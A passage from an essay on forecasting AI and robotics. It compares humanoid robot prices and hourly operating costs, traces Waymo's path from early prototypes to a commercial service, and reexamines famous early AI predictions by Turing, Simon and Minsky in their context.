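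| Robot | Year | Price at the time | In 2025 dollars | What the buyer got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda ASIMO | 2001 | $166,200 a year | $300,000 a year | Rental of a walking guide |
| PR2 | 2010 | $400,000 | $590,000 | Wheels, two arms, grippers, sensors |
| PR2 SE | 2011 | $285,000 | $410,000 | The same with one arm |
| Baxter | 2012 | $22,000 | $31,000 | Two imprecise arms, no locomotion |
| Unitree G1, basic | 2024 | $13,500 | $13,500 | Legs, two arms, no working hands |
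| 1X NEO | 2025 | $20,000 | $20,000 | Legs, two arms, hands, remote help |
| Agility Digit | 2025 | Over $178,000 | Over $178,000 | Legs and arms for moving warehouse containers |
| Unitree R1 Air | 2026 | $4,900 | $4,900 | Legs, two arms, rigid fists |

The price of a mobile robot with two arms and some kind of hand fell about thirtyfold in the 15 years from the PR2 to NEO. Computing per dollar improves about 75-fold over the same period at Epoch AI's rate. However, NEO's price is for early access and may not cover what the robot costs to make, and Digit, which companies buy for warehouse work, costs about nine times as much as NEO. The price trend therefore depends heavily on which robots a forecaster counts.

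### Parts costs and promised prices

A Bank of America research note, summarised in Lichtenberg's article, put the parts for a Chinese-made humanoid at $35,000 in 2025. Unitree sells the basic G1 for less than half that, so the bank was presumably pricing a larger, better-equipped robot. Western companies at the pilot stage were spending $90,000 to $100,000 to produce each robot. If NEO costs close to that much to make, 1X loses money on each sale.

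According to William Blair, an investment bank, more than half the cost of building a humanoid goes on joints and actuators, the motors and gears that move them. Cheaper chips don't reduce that cost, but these parts may be getting cheaper for other reasons. In August 2026 TechNode's *Unitree launches a seven-axis dexterous arm starting at RMB9,900* (2026) reported a price of about $1,400 for a single arm that is claimed to return to a position to within about 0.1 mm. If it is that accurate in factories, cheap arms no longer have to be as imprecise as Baxter's.

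Tesla's Optimus has had a projected price for longer than most humanoid robots. Elon Musk said in September 2022 that it would probably cost less than $20,000 and that Tesla would take orders within three to five years. In October 2024 he gave a range of $20,000 to $30,000. By March 2026, Lichtenberg reported, Musk was aiming for public sales by the end of 2027 and warning that the rollout would be "agonizingly slow". That target roughly fits his original timeline, but the public still couldn't buy an Optimus three and a half years after he first gave a price.

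The American company Realbotix also quotes a projected price. New Atlas' *Americans can now order a US-made tabletop humanoid for under $12,000* reports that its full humanoid with legs will cost $59,950. Realbotix has not delivered that robot or its cheaper model, an armless talking torso priced at $11,950 plus a monthly subscription.

Two forecasts of falling prices get a lot of attention:

- Bank of America expects the parts cost to fall from $35,000 in 2025 to under $17,000 by 2030, about 13% a year. It also expects annual shipments to grow from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030.
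- IDTechEx, a market research firm, expects the average selling price to fall from $114,700 in 2024 to $37,000 by 2030, about 17% a year, according to Malinga (2026), in *Humanoid robots closer to commercial reality*.

Both firms have a financial interest in the robot industry. Banks earn fees when robot companies raise money. IDTechEx sells its forecasts to the industry and based its cost model partly on interviews with people who work in it. The forecasts are also somewhat circular, because makers need high volumes to get cheap parts and low prices to sell in high volumes.

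The starting point is uncertain as well. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* mentions average selling prices as high as $200,000 in 2024, while IDTechEx gives $114,700 for the same year. An average can also fall because companies sell more small robots, even if no model gets cheaper. Still, the rates aren't outlandish, since both are slower than the fall in the price of computing, which is about 25% a year at Epoch AI's rate. At 17% a year, a tenfold fall takes about 12 years.

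### What an hour of work costs

Suppose a company buys a $20,000 robot and runs it for 2,000 hours a year, roughly one working shift. Nobody knows how long a humanoid will last in daily use. Brooks said that Rethink's arms had lifetimes of 35,000 hours, but they had no legs to wear out and never fell over. Three years, or 6,000 hours, is a more cautious guess for a humanoid. The purchase then costs $3.33 an hour, and maintenance at 10% of the price each year adds $1. If one person who costs $30 an hour watches ten robots, supervision adds $3. The total is $7.33 an hour before electricity, which is cheap.

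If the robot works at half a person's speed, it takes two hours to do what a person does in one, so the cost of that work doubles to $14.67. If it needs a remote operator all the time, the operator replaces the supervisor and costs $30 for every hour the robot runs.

| Cost of one hour's worth of human work | $20,000 robot | $100,000 robot |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed, one supervisor for ten robots | $7 | $25 |
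| Half speed, one supervisor for ten robots | $15 | $49 |
| Full speed, remote operator all the time | $34 | $52 |
| Half speed, remote operator all the time | $69 | $103 |

If an operator and a worker each cost $30 an hour, a robot that needs the operator full-time can't be cheaper than the worker, however little its body costs. It makes sense only if the operator earns less than the worker or people can't safely do the job. At half speed, the $20,000 robot breaks even if it needs the operator a little over a third of the time. The $100,000 robot never breaks even at that speed, because the body and its maintenance alone cost $43 for each hour's worth of work.

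IDTechEx thinks operating costs could fall below $5 an hour by around 2030 in factories that use their robots heavily. That is plausible on the same assumptions if its $37,000 robot works 6,000 hours a year. Purchase and maintenance then come to $2.67 an hour, and the remaining $2.33 would pay for one supervisor for every 13 robots. On a single shift, the same robot costs about $10 an hour, or about $20 for an hour's worth of work if it runs at half speed. IDTechEx cautions that lower costs are "not a sufficient reason to adopt", and Malinga reports that it also warns that robot and human hourly costs aren't directly comparable.

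Hours of use matter even more at home. A subscriber who uses NEO for an hour a day pays about $16 for each hour. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes an early press trial in which NEO took two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, with a person controlling it through a headset. At that speed it folds 30 pieces an hour, which costs about 55 cents each for the robot and another dollar each for a $30-an-hour operator. 1X can cover the operator's wages for a while, but cheaper motors don't reduce them.

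### Is the body the obstacle?

Moravec blamed the robot's brain rather than its body, because industrial robots already had arms good enough for manual work. He also wrote in Scientific American that a commercial robot must be reasonably priced, need no specialists to install it or change its routine, and work for at least six months before a problem stops it. Customers had rejected robots that ran perfectly for a month and then got stuck in corners or fell down stairs.

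One way to test his view is to have a person operate the robot remotely. If the robot then does the job well, its body is good enough and the control software is the obstacle. If it still struggles, the problem lies in the body or in the link between robot and operator.

Some of the evidence supports Moravec. The Robot Report's *2026 State of the Robotics Industry Report* (2026) describes a January 2026 demonstration in which Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot sorted car parts by itself, though an operator stepped in a few times when it picked one up wrongly. Figure, another American humanoid company, compared two versions of its control software on household chores in 30 unfamiliar homes. Market Business News reports that the version trained on a large dataset of human behaviour completed 56% of the trials, against 9% for the version without it. Figure says it kept the other training conditions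 the same, so the improvement came from the training data rather than better hands. But the company ran the test itself, and 56% is far from reliable.

NEO's press trial, by contrast, suggests that the body itself limits what a robot can do. With a person in control, the robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. A person using their own body would do both in a few seconds. The headset and connection delay probably explain some of this, but the operator also couldn't feel what the robot was touching, and better software can't give a hand a sense of touch it lacks. Carolina Parada, who heads robotics at Google DeepMind, told The Robot Report that a robot can learn almost anything that people can consistently demonstrate by remote control, but that tasks needing sensors it doesn't have are "still limited".

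Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, describes newer hands for the NEO robot with artificial tendons, touch sensors and control over how hard they grip, but adds that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

Moravec's example of industrial arms also leaves out two problems that a household robot has. Factory arms are bolted to the floor and plugged in, while the G1 runs for about two hours on a battery and would need four batteries for an eight-hour shift. Warehouse staff can easily swap batteries, but this adds to the cost of an hour's work. The second problem is that a household robot works around people, while factories usually keep industrial arms away from them.

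Safety is the harder of the two. Honda's *What We Learned From ASIMO* says that engineers worried about the robot falling where children were standing. After more than 25 years of research on two-legged robots, Honda concluded that a safe, fully autonomous one still needed long-term work, and began testing robots on wheels. Brooks also expects successful robots to have wheels, and Lichtenberg quotes him calling Musk's vision of domestic robots "pure fantasy thinking". According to The Robot Report, humanoids still had no official safety standards in early 2026. When BMW tried out Figure's robots in a car factory, it added barriers and partitions.

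Moravec was right that control was the bigger problem, but he was too quick to treat the body as solved. Strong, precise arms existed when he wrote, but not ones that were also cheap and safe around people, as Rethink found out.

Expensive bodies also make robot software slower and costlier to improve, because the software learns from data that robots have to collect, much of it while people operate them remotely. Stanford University's review says that the largest robot datasets contain at most about a million recorded tasks, whereas language models train on trillions of pieces of text. SMARTmania reports that every session with a remote operator also trains the model that controls 1X's NEO. This may be why 1X is willing to sell a robot that still needs so much help.

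## How long working prototypes take to become products

The two-stage forecast allows about a decade between the first working machine and machines on the market. Self-driving cars are a good test of that estimate. Engineers had cars that drove themselves on motorways in the 1980s, and more than thirty years later a company now sells hundreds of thousands of driverless rides. But the lag almost disappears if it is measured from the first car that could safely do without a driver.

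### From the motorway to the taxi

In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, Brooks recalls a 1987 conference in Santa Cruz, California, where the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns described a car that had driven itself at 90 km/h on the autobahn outside Munich. In October 1995 a car called Navlab V crossed the United States from Washington to San Diego. According to Scientific American, it drove itself more than 95% of the way, using a 25-MIPS laptop. The route is about 2,700 miles, so a person may have driven as many as 135 of them, which is acceptable in a car with a driver but not in a driverless taxi.

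The next big demonstrations were contests run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In 2005 several cars finished a 132-mile desert course with nobody inside. In 2007 several drove for half a day in simulated city traffic on a disused air base, where professional drivers drove the other cars and there were no pedestrians.

Companies then began promising driverless cars for about 2020. Elon Musk said in 2015 that Teslas would have "complete autonomy" by 2017. In 2019 he predicted that within a year there would be a million cars on the road that could drive without anyone paying attention. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, once hoped that driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son wouldn't need a licence.

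Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. The optimists were about right on when the first service would start but greatly overestimated how many cars there would be. In 2019 Urmson still expected tens of thousands of driverless vehicles within five years. In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 robotaxis, according to The Robot Report. That was probably most of its fleet.

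The lag depends on which of these events counts as the working prototype.

| Starting point | Year | Years to a public driverless service (2020) | Years to half a million paid rides a week (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dickmanns's motorway driving | 1987 | 33 | 39 |
| Navlab V crosses the United States | 1995 | 25 | 31 |
| Cars finish the desert race | 2005 | 15 | 21 |
| Cars finish the urban contest | 2007 | 13 | 19 |
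| Google's prototype takes Brooks onto a Californian freeway | 2012 | 8 | 14 |
| Waymo opens its driverless service | 2020 | 0 | 6 |

Choosing to count from around 2010 to the first service gives a ten-year lag. But the earlier machines could do only the easy part of the job that Waymo sells, and engineers spent most of the next three decades on the rest. Brooks's explanation is that rare, awkward situations hold up deployment, and that average performance is a poor guide to how a machine will handle them. On this reading, nearly all of the delay came before the first machine that really worked, and almost none between that machine and the market.

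If the first date in a forecast about strong AI refers to an impressive demonstration, a decade is probably too short to turn it into a product. But if the date refers to a machine that can reliably do the full range of a person's work, the hardest engineering is already done by then.

Brooks seems to have confused the date when computers will be able to drive with the date when driverless cars will have replaced ordinary ones. In 2019 he cited Urmson's view that driverless cars would join the roads "over the next 30 to 50 years". He argued that AGI must be at least as far away, because a machine with general human intelligence ought to be able to drive. A reader replied with other interviews in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years and a gradual spread over the following decades. Brooks answered that Urmson's 30 to 50 years referred to cars that can drive anywhere. The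 reader's quotations fit better with a forecast of how long it would take to replace the world's cars, which tells us very little about when a computer will be able to drive one.

### The size of the service in 2026

By September 2026 Waymo had about 4,000 cars in 15 cities and was selling more than half a million rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* (2026). Brooks wrote that summer that Waymo had permission to run about 4,000 cars in San Francisco alone, but this looks like the national figure. Bloomberg estimated that Waymo had just over 1,200 cars in San Francisco, over 900 in Los Angeles and over 500 in Phoenix, according to Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026).

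Waymo's fleet had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026 and was adding about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo's share is roughly 0.006%. If its annual mileage doubled every year, it would take seven or eight years to reach 1%.

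UA.News relays reports that Waymo plans to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later, and that it has just borrowed $5 billion to expand. Figures from California suggest that it may be hard to find passengers for them. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo provided 1.53 million driverless rides there in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. But 47.9% of the miles its cars drove in the state that quarter were without a passenger, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests several possible reasons, including that the fleet has outgrown demand and that some cars are getting ready for new areas.

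Waymo's service has also shrunk at times. Waymo took its cars off freeways in May 2026 after safety incidents and began putting them back at the end of July. Rides in California fell 3% between the second and third quarters. Michael Brous, the finance chief of Lyft, which looks after Waymo's cars in Nashville, expects robotaxis to take "a long time" to reach a meaningful scale. Sriram's *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end* lists Brous's reasons as hardware, regulation, day-to-day operations and a public backlash against AI.

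Waymo's safety record is much better than its growth record. According to El Español, Waymo's own data show 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. If those figures are accurate, safety is no longer a good reason to call the cars prototypes.

These cars may not count as driverless, though. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks describes three groups of people who help them. Customer agents take calls from passengers. Remote staff can tell a car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, or to turn left instead of right. Gig workers go out to shut doors that passengers have left open.

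According to Hubbard's data, Waymo recorded 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California in the third quarter, about 4 for every 100 rides, or one every 200 miles. If each stop took ten minutes of someone's time, which is probably an overestimate, the total would be 27,000 hours. The cars drove 33.3 million miles, which would take about 1.7 million hours at an average of 20 miles an hour. One remote worker could then cover about 60 cars, before allowing for quiet periods and for the staff who charge and clean the cars. Conventional taxis each need a driver, so most of the saving in labour is real, even if Brooks is right that Waymo's cars don't do everything themselves.

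### Moravec's four generations

Moravec expected simple robots to go on sale decades before human-level ones, so the early steps of his forecast can already be checked.

Ten years after his 1993 schedule, Moravec (2003), in *Robots, After All*, put the first, lizard-like generation of robots at 2020 and human-like robots up to 50 years away. Scientific American's version of his forecast gives the earlier dates of 2010 and 2040, though its text describes the computers of 2008. It updates a 1999 article, so those dates are probably left over from the original.

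His estimate of the computing power a useful robot needed also rose. In 2003 he wrote that a robot with the mental power of a guppy, about 1,000 MIPS, could find its way around unfamiliar places reliably enough for industry and eventually for homes. In the later article he raised the guppy figure to 10,000 MIPS. By then ordinary desktop computers had passed 1,000 MIPS, but nobody was selling the robot he had described.

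| Generation | Date given in 1993 | Date given in 2003 | What it should be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 2000–2010 | 2020 | Almost any simple chore, if someone programs it |
| Mouse | 2010–2020 | About 2033 | Get better at a job with practice |
| Monkey | 2020–2030 | About 2043 | Rehearse in simulation and learn by imitation |
| Human | 2030–2040 | By about 2053 | Reason in general terms |

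Moravec's first generation of robots was supposed to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. In 2010 a household could buy a robot lawnmower or a Roomba, which vacuumed but moved around at random and got stuck in clutter. The computing power he specified for the first generation, 20,000 MIPS, was available on time, by 2010, but no machine on sale could do the other chores. Factories had carts that followed buried wires or markers. They also had a few carts from Moravec's own company, Seegrid, that could learn a route when a person led them along it once. Seegrid had sold its first dozen by late 2007.

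By 2020 one of his narrower forecasts had come true. In 2003 he had predicted that within ten years vacuum cleaners sold at consumer prices would learn their way around a house and go to a dock to recharge and empty their dust. iRobot, the maker of the Roomba, started selling one in 2018, about five years late. Households still couldn't buy a robot that picked things up in 2020.

In 2026, robots can barely handle general work in the home. 1X planned to ship its first NEO robots to American homes during the year, but NEO relies on remote operators for difficult jobs. Brooks wrote that summer that no laboratory had shown a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps. He has a stake in the argument because he runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, but he also co-founded iRobot, which has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes.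 The first generation of general-purpose home robots is at least 16 years late by the 1993 schedule and at least six years late by the 2003 one.

Factories and warehouses did better because their owners could choose the job and arrange the building around the robot. Amazon bought Kiva Systems, which made robotic carts that move shelves, for $775 million in 2012, and put its millionth robot to work in 2025, according to The Robot Report. That is fast for hardware, and closer to the decade in the two-stage forecast than anything achieved in the home. But Kiva's robots were already working in customers' warehouses when Amazon bought the company, and Amazon's robots do only a few set jobs, unlike Moravec's general-purpose robot.

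The bigger problem for Moravec's schedule is that abilities arrived in a different order. He expected reasoning to come last, in robots that already understood the physical world, but language models could discuss housework in detail before any robot could do it reliably. Developers are now adding those models to robots. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 takes in images and instructions, reasons about the task and then produces motor commands. Developers are therefore trying to use abilities Moravec expected in the fourth generation of robots to build the first, which he compared to lizards.

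So his late dates may prove more accurate than his early ones. AI reasoning advanced before robots could do housework, which makes the missed date for the first generation weak evidence against 2040. It would be stronger evidence if each generation had to follow the one before by a decade, because a lizard-like robot in the late 2020s would then mean a human-like one in the late 2050s.

### What humanoid robots were paid to do

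Humanoid robots are the products closest to what Moravec had in mind, and makers now sell them in quantity. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), citing Xinhua, reports that Chinese makers shipped 14,400 in 2025, about 80% of the world total, which implies roughly 18,000 worldwide. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) reports that shipments exceeded that worldwide total in the first half of 2026. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

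Most of the growth came from robots that greet and guide people in theme parks, shops and tourist sites. The market leader, AgiBot, expects to have about 1,000 in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of 2026. These are real sales, but the work is undemanding. A robot guide can repeat a prepared routine, and staff are close by if it gets stuck. Visitors also come partly to look at the robot, an attraction that will fade as robots become common.

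Unitree, which was second with 26.1% of third-quarter shipments, sells mainly to researchers, teachers, developers and entertainers, usually in small batches. A university that buys its G1 robot wants something to program, so the sale shows that the hardware is worth the price to a laboratory, but not that the robot can do a person's job.

Some robots do handle goods. Galbot, a Chinese company with 5% of the market, runs small unstaffed shops with its robots, and its pharmacy project with the delivery company Meituan has gone from trials to everyday use. Agility's Digit has moved more than 100,000 containers in paid warehouse work for the logistics company GXO. That is not a lot of work, since a person moving one container every 30 seconds would move 100,000 in about 830 hours, or five months of full-time work. Figure claims to have had robots with a paying customer since December 2024.

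Factory use is still at an early stage despite the sales figures. UBTech, another Chinese maker, raised its 2026 target for its industrial Walker S robots to 5,000. But Counterpoint still describes manufacturing and warehouse projects as proofs of concept and expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

Shipment figures combine robots that work on their own, robots that a person controls remotely and robots that dance on stage. Makers have little reason to publish separate figures, since remote control makes a product look less finished. NEO is unusual because 1X openly sells the operator's help as part of the service. For other robots, a repeat order from a warehouse that has used them for a year would be much better evidence of useful work than a large first order.

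Shipment forecasts have been both too low and too high. RoboticsTomorrow's *Humanoid Robots* (April 2025) gave a baseline forecast of just over 40,000 humanoids a year by 2032. Makers have almost certainly reached that number in 2026, six years early, unless the two counts define a humanoid very differently. Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 for 2026 looks far too high, because makers would have to ship 52,000 in the last quarter to meet it, more than three times as many as in the third.

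RoboticsTomorrow forecast too few humanoids, but it may still be right that they will have a very small share of the market for years. It expected the 40,000 robots to bring in $2 billion, or about $50,000 each, which is a reasonable price for a machine that replaces labour. AgiBot's revenue for the first half of 2026 was about $300 million, and it shipped 9,700 humanoids, so it earned at most $31,000 for each. Sales have grown quickly in part because many of the robots are cheaper and less capable than the ones forecasters expected.

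Outside experts on AI have tended to expect less than company leaders do. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the same panel's experts and forecasters with strong track records both expected AI to have a bigger impact than they had nine months earlier. As with the humanoid forecast, experts who are cautious about the industry's promises can still underestimate what happens.

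### Slow hardware and fast software

Brooks thinks people get these dates wrong because they treat several slow processes as one. He estimates that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations. A well-engineered product takes another 20 years or more to reach mass adoption if it is software, and longer if it is hardware. A technology takes over 50 years of use at scale to reshape the economy, as electricity in the home and container shipping did.

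Brooks attributes the second delay to the fact that satisfying a few dozen customers proves very little about whether a product will satisfy a few million. A maker has to find suppliers, build factories, install the product and help customers when it fails. Buyers wait to see how others get on, or don't want to change how they work. As an example, Brooks describes a Waymo trip that left him somewhere other than his house, even after 20 minutes on the line with customer support.

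Cleaning robots fit his timetable. iRobot launched the Roomba in 2002 and took more than 20 years to sell the 55 million machines. Despite those sales, the company went into bankruptcy in December 2025. Amazon's warehouse robots are a partial exception, because Amazon both made and used them and so didn't have to persuade anyone else to rearrange a building.

Brooks's figures are rules of thumb from well-chosen examples. His main software example is Linux, the free operating system that began in 1991. He notes that Microsoft didn't adopt it until 2012, but Microsoft sold a competing system and had reason to delay. Many other companies were running their websites on Linux by 2000. Almost any technology looks slow if you measure to the date when the last big company adopted it.

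ChatGPT is a much harder case for him. OpenAI released it in November 2022, and it had 100 million weekly users a year later and 1.2 billion, more than a tenth of the world's population, in September 2026. OpenAI had published GPT-3, the language model from which ChatGPT's first model descended, in 2020 and began charging developers for access the same year, so there was hardly any gap between the laboratory and the product.

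It spread that fast because people already owned the phones and computers they needed. Most users pay nothing, and a bad answer usually wastes a few minutes of their time. None of this is true of a car or a household robot. The number of weekly users is also a weak measure of commercial success, since someone who asks for one recipe counts the same as someone who uses it for half their work.

The share of businesses using AI grew more slowly than ChatGPT's user base. The US Census Bureau's business survey found that about 4% of firms were using AI to produce goods or services in autumn 2023, and a little over 9% by mid-2025. ChatGPT's weekly users grew at least fivefold over roughly the same period. The bureau later asked about AI use in any part of the business, which gave much higher figures that can't be compared with the earlier ones.

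The survey probably understates how much AI people use at work, because it counts a shop with five staff the same as a bank with fifty thousand, and a manager may not know what employees type into a chatbot. But the gap is also what Brooks's argument predicts. One person can start using a program in a minute, but even when software gets cheaper, a firm still has to decide who checks the output, who is responsible for mistakes and which jobs to reorganise.

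### When ten years is too long, and when it is too short

A strong AI that works through a computer would almost certainly take less than ten years to go from working prototype to first commercial version. The developer could rent it out over the internet, as AI companies already do with weaker models, and customers would need no new equipment. A very high running cost could delay its release, as could a decision by the developer or a government to keep it off the market. Even then, weaker versions would already be on sale, because developers now pay for each model partly by selling earlier ones.

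Ten years is too short an estimate for a machine with a body to go from first demonstration to product. Self-driving cars took 13 years to get from the urban contest to a public service in part of one city, and they had been demonstrated long before the contest. Household robots have farther to go, because homes vary more than roads and have nothing like lane markings to guide a robot. The better humanoids of 2026 are perhaps where self-driving cars were in the 1990s or 2000s, able to do part of the job some of the time. A strong AI to control them could shorten the wait considerably, but the robots would still need hands that can feel, factories to build them and evidence that they won't fall on a child.

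Ten years fits best when the first machine already does its job without help and "commercial" means common enough to matter. Waymo will reach that point in 2030. If it has 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 and then doubles its fleet every year, it will have 160,000 by the end of 2030. That fleet would be a large business in many American cities and about one in 1,800 vehicles on the country's roads.

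## Famous predictions read in context

Several founders of AI expected strong AI to arrive decades ago, and they were wrong. People who doubt that it is near often cite these predictions. Writers usually leave out the conditions attached to them, and a journalist may have invented one of the most famous.

### Turing's two dates

Before artificial intelligence had a name, Alan Turing (1950) described an "imitation game", now known as the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. He believed that in about fifty years a computer with storage for about 10⁹ binary digits could play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes, which means the computer would fool interrogators at least 30% of the time.

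Turing gave no date for human-level AI, though people often treat his prediction as a forecast that it would arrive by 2000. He wrote only that "we may hope" machines will eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields.

Turing's actual forecast came true about 25 years late. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran five-minute tests in which each interrogator talked to a person and a program at the same time. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to act like an introverted young person who used slang. Without those instructions, they picked it 36% of the time, which still meets his standard. They picked the older GPT-4o only 21% of the time.

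Passing this test means less than Turing probably hoped. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, fooled interrogators 23% of the time, seven points short of his pass mark. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. Programs do worse when they have to speak. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges took the best speech system for a human 37.8% of the time in English, compared with 86.7% for real people.

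Turing thought the problem was mainly one of programming. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people could write the whole program in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He wanted a faster way, and suggested building a simple machine that could learn and then teaching it like a child. That approach is much closer to how developers make language models than the hand-written rules most researchers used for the next few decades were.

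Turing's hardware estimates were far too low. Meta's Llama 3.1, which interrogators judged to be human 56% of the time when it had the same instructions as GPT-4.5, has 405 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6,500 times the storage Turing allowed. He also thought the computers of 1950 were probably fast enough, but at roughly a thousand instructions a second, one of them would take about 25 years to produce one token of Llama's output.

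Turing gave a very different date in January 1952, in a BBC radio discussion published as *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* The mathematician Max Newman suggested it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance in the test "with no questions barred". Turing agreed, and said "at least 100 years".

IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, by the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, goes too far in using this remark to call it a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass around 2000, because his own paper contains that forecast. The two dates probably refer to different standards, since fooling some people for five minutes is much easier than withstanding any question a jury can think of. Turing may also have become more careful. A BBC producer who met him in 1950 suspected that readers had disliked the paper and that this was making him "excessively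 cautious".

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who also took part in the broadcast, complained that since the time of Descartes people had been promising an artificial copy of a man within "3 or 4 or maybe 50" years. So people were already complaining that such forecasts were always too early before AI research began.

### Simon on chess and on work

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave his best-known forecast in an after-dinner talk in Pittsburgh in November 1957. The printed version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), contains four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, and one would write music that critics thought had considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs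 or qualitative statements about them.

The chess prediction took forty years to come true instead of ten, if Deep Blue's win over Kasparov in 1997 counts. The theorem prediction is harder to date. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, but it didn't discover the theorem, because people had already posed the problem. Whether the music prediction has come true depends on which critics count. Psychologists never turned most of their theories into programs.

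Simon and Newell had very little evidence for such short timelines. The extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) mention a program that could tell the letter O from the letter A, one that proved theorems in logic and one that played a fair game of checkers. The existing chess programs could handle only "the rudiments" of the game. Simon warned his audience that there were still very few successful examples before he made the predictions.

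Simon expected programs to succeed through heuristics, rules of thumb that let a player ignore most of the possible moves. Deep Blue used heuristics too, but it also examined about 200 million positions a second, which no computer of the 1960s could have done. A chess player quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* had read the articles on the chess program behind the prediction and laughed, because he "knew too much about chess". The player also dated the talk to 1956, a year too early, and people often retell these stories just as loosely.

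Simon added that machines would handle the full range of problems that people do "in a visible future". This is the closest the talk comes to forecasting strong AI, but he gave no date, so the forecast can't be checked against a particular year.

In 1960, Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser, who tracked down the originals of many early forecasts, quotes the rest of the passage, in which Simon said people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs. These included work in rough surroundings, operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services. He expected people to be only "somewhat less involved" in the daily work of organisations.

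Muehlhauser thinks this makes it unclear whether Simon was forecasting human-level AI. But comparative advantage doesn't require people to be better than machines at anything. Suppose a machine does bookkeeping 100 times as fast as a person and digs twice as fast. If such machines are scarce, their owners will use them for bookkeeping and hire people to dig. So Simon could have believed both that machines would be able to do every job and that people would still have plenty of work.

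Simon's claim about what machines could do was as bold as it sounds, and by 1980 it had failed. His economic forecast was more modest than the usual retelling suggests, since he did not expect machines to take over all work by then. He thought people would keep their advantage in rough physical jobs, and that view has held up well. In 2026, household robots still struggle with a dishwasher, although language models can draft a contract.

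### Minsky, McCarthy and the article in *Life*

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He was 33 then and died in 2016. The word "may", which people tend to leave out, makes this a statement about what was possible, not a forecast that failed when he died.

In 1967 he made a much more definite forecast. He was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's reach, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. This leading expert's forecast failed badly, because although computers could by then beat nearly everyone at chess, they couldn't hold a sensible conversation or reliably identify what was in a photograph.

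The most often repeated quotation comes from a November 1970 article in *Life* magazine by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, and saying it would reach genius level a few months later. Darrach wrote that other researchers thought this a little optimistic and often suggested 15 years.

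Minsky denied saying it. According to the histories that Muehlhauser consulted, Minsky was angry and wrote a long rebuttal soon after the article came out, and he later called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, a Shakey researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

Darrach's errors are good reasons to believe them. He misspelled Shakey's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that the robot could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, but it could barely get down a straight corridor.

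Minsky's account of what he believed instead is less convincing. He recalled sharing John McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take "four to four hundred years". But the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that view dates from 1981, and the 1967 book expresses a very different view. Minsky probably never promised a machine by 1978, but he may well have expected one by the 1990s.

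McCarthy's recorded forecasts also vary by year. Moravec wrote 25 years after the fact that McCarthy's goal in 1963 was to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. In 1977 McCarthy told a reporter that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that he thought it would take "five to 500 years". A 1978 article reports that he gave the same range for domestic robots, which are a different kind of machine.

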